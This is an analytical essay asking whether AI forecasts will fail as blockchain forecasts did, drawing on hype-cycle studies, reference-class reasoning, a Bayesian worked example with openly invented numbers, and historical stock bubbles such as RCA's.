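The commentary in DT Next draws the closest parallel, calling AI "a textbook example of a tech hype cycle". It compares Kodak, whose shares soared when it launched a vague cryptocurrency called KodakCoin, with BuzzFeed, whose shares more than doubled when it announced that AI would generate quizzes and other content. BuzzFeed kept struggling and later closed its news division. CNET, a technology news site, published AI-written articles full of errors. These cases show that investors and managers were too enthusiastic about both technologies. They are weaker evidence about AI itself, because CNET's models are now years out of date and BuzzFeed's business was already in trouble. The commentary ends by advising firms to use AI to help staff rather than replace them, which assumes that AI is useful.

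White (2024), known for her criticism of crypto, tested AI tools on her own work in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* She says she had dismissed language models after a few poor early results. Later, a model found real mistakes in her newsletter but also flagged some that did not exist. ChatGPT wrote a short program that worked without changes, but a coding assistant got in her way so much on another project that she turned it off. She concluded that AI is more broadly useful than blockchain, but that its benefits are too small to justify harms such as its electricity use, low pay for the workers who label data, and large amounts of junk text.

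White also made a forecast, though her judgement about costs and benefits does not depend on one. She wrote that nobody could build "a hundred-billion-dollar industry" around a technology that is only "kind of useful". By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $105 billion a year. Her description of the tools was fair in 2024, but they improved faster than she expected.

The technology conference NEXT considers AI more substantial than blockchain and worries mainly about corporate power. The internet platforms that blockchain was supposed to break up are now stronger than ever. AI needs more money and energy than blockchain did, so NEXT expects even fewer companies to control it. This concern is nearly the opposite of expecting AI to fail, since a useless technology would not give its owners much power.

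*On the AI Future and the Crypto Future* (2026), an essay by someone who works in crypto, rejects the comparison. It argues that AI had a moment when outsiders could see that it worked, with the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and then ChatGPT, and that crypto never had one outside speculation. In early 2020 the computing company CoreWeave was using its chips to mine ether because that was a better use for them than AI. The essay is more believable on crypto than on AI, because its author has little to gain from criticizing the crypto industry but thinks AI may destroy humanity and so has strong views about its power.

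The comparison has also divided effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and spends much of it on reducing risks from advanced AI. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was one of its largest donors until the exchange collapsed in 2022. In late 2025, critics inside the movement argued that an AI crash was likely, would be much larger than the FTX collapse, and should make members rethink their belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. They cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

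Others replied that "unlikely" can mean a one-in-ten chance, which would be enough to justify the spending on safety. Critics answered that the same money could go towards preventing nuclear war. One participant pointed out that high share prices could make sense without AGI if AI makes office workers much more productive. In that case, a crash would show that investors had overestimated profits, but it would be little evidence of how soon AGI might come.

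### How far the resemblance goes

Blockchain forecasts mostly failed, although token prices and stablecoins grew. Forecasts by the World Economic Forum, PwC and Santander missed. El Salvador adopted bitcoin as a national currency and later reversed course, and financial firms that set up crypto teams around 2018 have since wound them down, according to *On the AI Future and the Crypto Future*.

The two sets of forecasts also resemble each other. PwC and Gartner published forecasts for both technologies, and PwC's estimate of what AI will add to output in 2030 is about nine times its estimate for blockchain. Promoters of both technologies gave similar warnings. Shermin Voshmgir, a blockchain advocate, told NEXT's audience in 2017 that people who got the technology wrong could create a "centralised control machine". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that without enough infrastructure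 AI would become a resource that "wars get fought over". Since blockchain's promoters issued such warnings too, a warning like Altman's doesn't prove that AI is powerful.

According to the crypto essay, the best-known veterans of crypto are business owners who profit from enthusiasm, while some of the longest-standing commentators on AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, want to slow it down. That makes it harder to explain all the strong claims about AI as sales talk, but people can be sincerely wrong about a technology for decades.

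The resemblance is weakest for capability forecasts, because many AI forecasts name a test, a score and a date, and blockchain forecasts rarely did.

### Do forecasts that sound alike fail alike?

Gartner's hype cycle is a curve on which technologies rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly towards ordinary use. Gartner's 2016 list of emerging technologies put both blockchain and machine learning at the peak, as Analytics India Magazine reported at the time. Gartner thought people were far too excited about both. By 2024 about 3% of German companies used blockchain, and by 2026 more than half used AI. A forecast based on hype in 2016 would have been the same for both technologies and badly wrong about one.

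Defenders of the analogy can make a stronger case by comparing forecasts rather than technologies. In the 1990s, futurologists predicted that within a couple of years everyone would do all their shopping online, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). The internet succeeded, but the forecast was decades too early. On this reading, people who make such forecasts give dates that are too early and sums that are too large, even when the technology succeeds.

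Nanotechnology fits this version well. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast a $1 trillion nanotechnology market by 2015. In 2019 the market for the two most hyped materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, was worth far less than $5 billion, according to *What's Behind Technological Hype?* in Issues in Science and Technology. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the forecast may have included ordinary products containing a little nanotechnology. But those products would have to add a great deal to close a 200-fold gap.

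Driverless cars came years later than forecast, but the revenue of AI companies beat the forecasts. So an AI forecast's resemblance to the blockchain forecasts is, on its own, some reason to push its date back but no good reason to conclude that the technology will fail.

### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely something is in a new case. Two reasonable classes can give very different estimates. Suppose a charity had wanted to know in 2021 how likely FTX was to fail within five years. About 45% of new American businesses close within five years, so using them as the class would have given a 45% chance. If the charity had instead assumed that 5% of crypto exchanges fail each year, the chance would have been 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%.

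People who discuss AI choose from a longer menu:

| Technology | Enthusiasm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | huge, with a share crash in 2000 | nearly universal |
| Smartphones | modest in Gartner's lists | nearly universal |
| Cloud computing | steady growth without a boom or bust | 46.5% of German companies by 2023 |
| 3D television | heavy promotion from 2010 | the last big makers stopped in 2017 |
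| Metaverse (shared virtual worlds) | more than $40 billion from Meta, Facebook's owner | abandoned by Meta, according to DT Next |
| 3D printers at home | predictions of one in every house | rare |

Sceptics can argue that hyped technologies always fail by citing 3D television, the metaverse and home printers, and enthusiasts can argue that they always succeed by citing the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. But smartphones and cloud computing may not have been hyped technologies at all. The blockchain critic David Gerard points out that smartphones were already past the peak when they first appeared on Gartner's hype curve in 2006, and The Economist describes cloud computing as having risen "in a pretty straight line".

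Goldfarb and Kirsch, the bubble researchers, explain the error with racehorses. Suppose a breeder finds that most winners of the Triple Crown races ate more oats than vegetables. The breeder should not change every horse's diet yet, because the losers may have eaten the same. Someone who lists failed technologies and finds an extravagant forecast behind each one has made the same mistake. The remedy is to start with a list of technologies drawn up before the results were known and follow every entry.

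### What happened to everything on the list

Michael Mullany, a technology investor, looked for such a study of Gartner's lists in 2016, found none and did it himself. His article, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), appeared in Machine Learning Times. The first list, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, a way of organising software now so common that hardly anyone mentions it; "emergent computing", which vanished; and speech recognition, which took decades longer than people expected.

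Mullany doubted that the typical technology follows Gartner's curve. In a passage Gerard quotes, he says people think it does because they are surrounded by the technologies that succeeded and forget the rest, and because they remember their own past predictions as better than they were.

The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from invention to excitement to disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These figures imply that about half of all the technologies fell into the trough, since 40% of a half is a fifth. The overall success rate is higher than a fifth, because some technologies, such as cloud computing, spread without a bust.

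In a personal blog post, Dahlen (2025) reports that 31% of technologies at the peak of hype succeed, taking more than seven years on average to reach the mainstream. In a second post, Dahlen (2025) reports a success rate of only 18% for all the technologies that Gartner tracks. Dahlen doesn't explain the method in either post, but the difference is plausible because many of the tracked technologies never attract enough attention to reach the peak.

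All these rates share the weaknesses of Gartner's lists. Gartner's analysts decide which technologies to include and where to place them. Dahlen puts the typical stay on the list at a year and a half, and a technology that drops off may have failed or returned under another name. A technology can also become mainstream without transforming the economy. If 18% to 31% of hyped technologies become mainstream and a third to a half of those transform the economy, then 6% to 15% of hyped technologies do so.

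The result of such a count also depends on when it is made. Duarte and Zhang (2025), in *techno-optimism and the flop*, look back at the ten "breakthrough technologies" that MIT Technology Review has chosen each year since 2001. Many flopped, including phones with 3D displays and cars that avoid crashes by talking to each other. But they note that some choices laid the foundation for later breakthroughs. Natural language processing, which the magazine picked in 2001, led to today's chatbots. A count made in 2015 could have listed it among the disappointments. AI as a whole had already disappointed its backers twice by then, in the 1970s and the 1990s.

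Blockchain's defenders also use this argument. Gerard complains that whenever prices fall, they cite Gartner's curve as proof that recovery must follow. He objects that nobody has evidence of recovery yet at the bottom of the trough. He would accept as evidence a working use that could not exist without the technology.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a base rate with new evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 hyped technologies prove transformative and that consultancies publish huge forecasts for all 100. A huge forecast for one of them is then no evidence that it will be transformative, so its chance stays at 10%.

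Now suppose that 60% of the successes show fast, broad use within a few years, and that 5% of the failures do. That makes 6 successes and 4.5 failures, so a technology with fast, broad use has a chance of 6 ÷ 10.5, or 57%. The rule is easier to apply with odds:

new odds = old odds × (share of successes with the evidence ÷ share of failures with it)

The old odds are 10 to 90, or 1/9. The evidence multiplies them by 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12, which gives 12/9, or 57%. Other inputs give very different results:

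| Hyped technologies that transform | Successes with fast, broad use | Failures with fast, broad use | Chance after seeing such use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 60% | 40% | 14% |

The share of failures that had fast, broad use is the hardest input to estimate, and it depends on what counts as use. If downloads of crypto trading apps count, blockchain had fast, broad use, other failures probably did too, and the right row is near the bottom. If only regular use at work counts, blockchain did not qualify and AI does. The blockchain case is most helpful here, because it shows which measures of use a failing technology can score well on.

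Adding blockchain to the list of failed technologies barely changes the forecast for AI. Suppose the base rate of 10% came from 50 technologies, 5 of which succeeded. Adding blockchain makes it 5 out of 51, which lowers the chance that AI succeeds, given its fast, broad use, from 57.1% to 56.6%. Blockchain may deserve more weight than the other failures because the same firms hyped both it and AI in the same decade. Counting it as ten failures would lower the chance to about 52%.

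The evidence for AI is also easy to overcount. Survey figures from firms, survey figures from workers and the sales of AI companies all rise when more people use AI, so they largely measure the same thing. Treating them as three separate pieces of evidence and multiplying the odds by 12 for each would put the probability above 99%, which is far too high.

Better evidence comes from asking, as *What's Behind Technological Hype?* suggests, whether customers already use the technology, whether its costs are falling, how they compare with the old technology's costs, and how similar technologies have done. In 2019 the essay was pessimistic about AI on most of these points. It noted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had lost about $580 million in 2017, and it took the disappointments of "Big Data" as the nearest precedent. Firms now use AI widely and its costs are falling fast, so some of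 these answers have changed.

OpenMind's *blinded by the hype* proposes the simpler test of comparing a new technology's sales with those of earlier successes at the same age. It found that people were not buying the new technologies in large numbers. That is no longer true of AI, though large sales can still come from customers who are experimenting.

The 57% is the chance that a technology proves transformative at some point, but most AI forecasts also give a date. If only a third of transformative technologies had most of their effect within a decade, the chance of transformation within a decade would be 19%. Someone can therefore think AI will probably transform the economy and still expect most forecasts that it will do so by 2030 to be wrong.

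### Value forecasts without a test

The blockchain case justifies ignoring uncheckable forecasts of a technology's total value, such as Gartner's $3.1 trillion for blockchain and its $3.9 trillion for AI. Ignoring them means leaving one's own estimate unchanged, not lowering it.

Claims without numbers should be treated the same way. Gartner (2026) wrote in October that AI investment "remains strong, but value realization remains uneven". That is probably true, but it would be true whether a tenth of firms gained a lot or nine tenths did. It would have been more useful to report the share of firms that had cut a specific cost by a specific amount.

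*What's Behind Technological Hype?* recommends that academics and journalists regularly score old forecasts, because forecasters do better when they expect someone to check. Scored this way, the essay itself was right to doubt IBM's Watson but less right about electric cars, which have since grown to more than a fifth of new car sales worldwide.

### AI and AI companies

A forecast about a technology can be right even when a forecast about the companies that sell it is wrong. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio maker, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch calculate that, even counting dividends, the shares did not regain their peak until the 1960s, when RCA earned most of its money from television. Yet most American homes had a radio by the end of the 1930s. Someone who bought RCA shares at the 1929 peak because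 they expected radio to change daily life was right about radio, but had lost 97% of their money by 1932.

The telephone shows the same gap in the other direction. In mid-1879, new shares in Alexander Graham Bell's company had a face value of $100 but sold for only $50. Within months, the last of them sold for $600. The telephone had hardly changed, but the telegraph company Western Union had settled its legal dispute with Bell and agreed to stay out of the telephone business.

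A price war could also sink AI companies' shares while use of AI kept growing. In a Financial Times column, *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill (2025) writes that Silicon Valley investors answer warnings about valuations by distinguishing a "good" industrial bubble, which builds something lasting, from a "bad" financial one. Thornhill thinks AI is probably both.

A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence against AI. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018) examined 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000 and found bubbles in the shares of the companies behind 73% of them. The bubbles were larger for more radical innovations. The sample contains only innovations that became important, so it cannot show how often failed technologies have bubbles. If the rate for failures were 80%, a crash would lower the 57% in the worked example to about 55%, far too little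 to justify the change of mind that critics in effective altruism hope for.

A crash could still delay AI by cutting off its funding. The 2018 study also found that companies raised new capital in proportion to the size of the bubble, and AI developers rely on investors to pay for ever larger training runs. Forecasts that assume those runs will continue should be lowered if the funding stops. The internet was better placed to recover from the dot-com crash because telecoms companies had already laid fibre-optic cables that carried its traffic for decades afterwards. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a long pause in investment would leave much less usable infrastructure.
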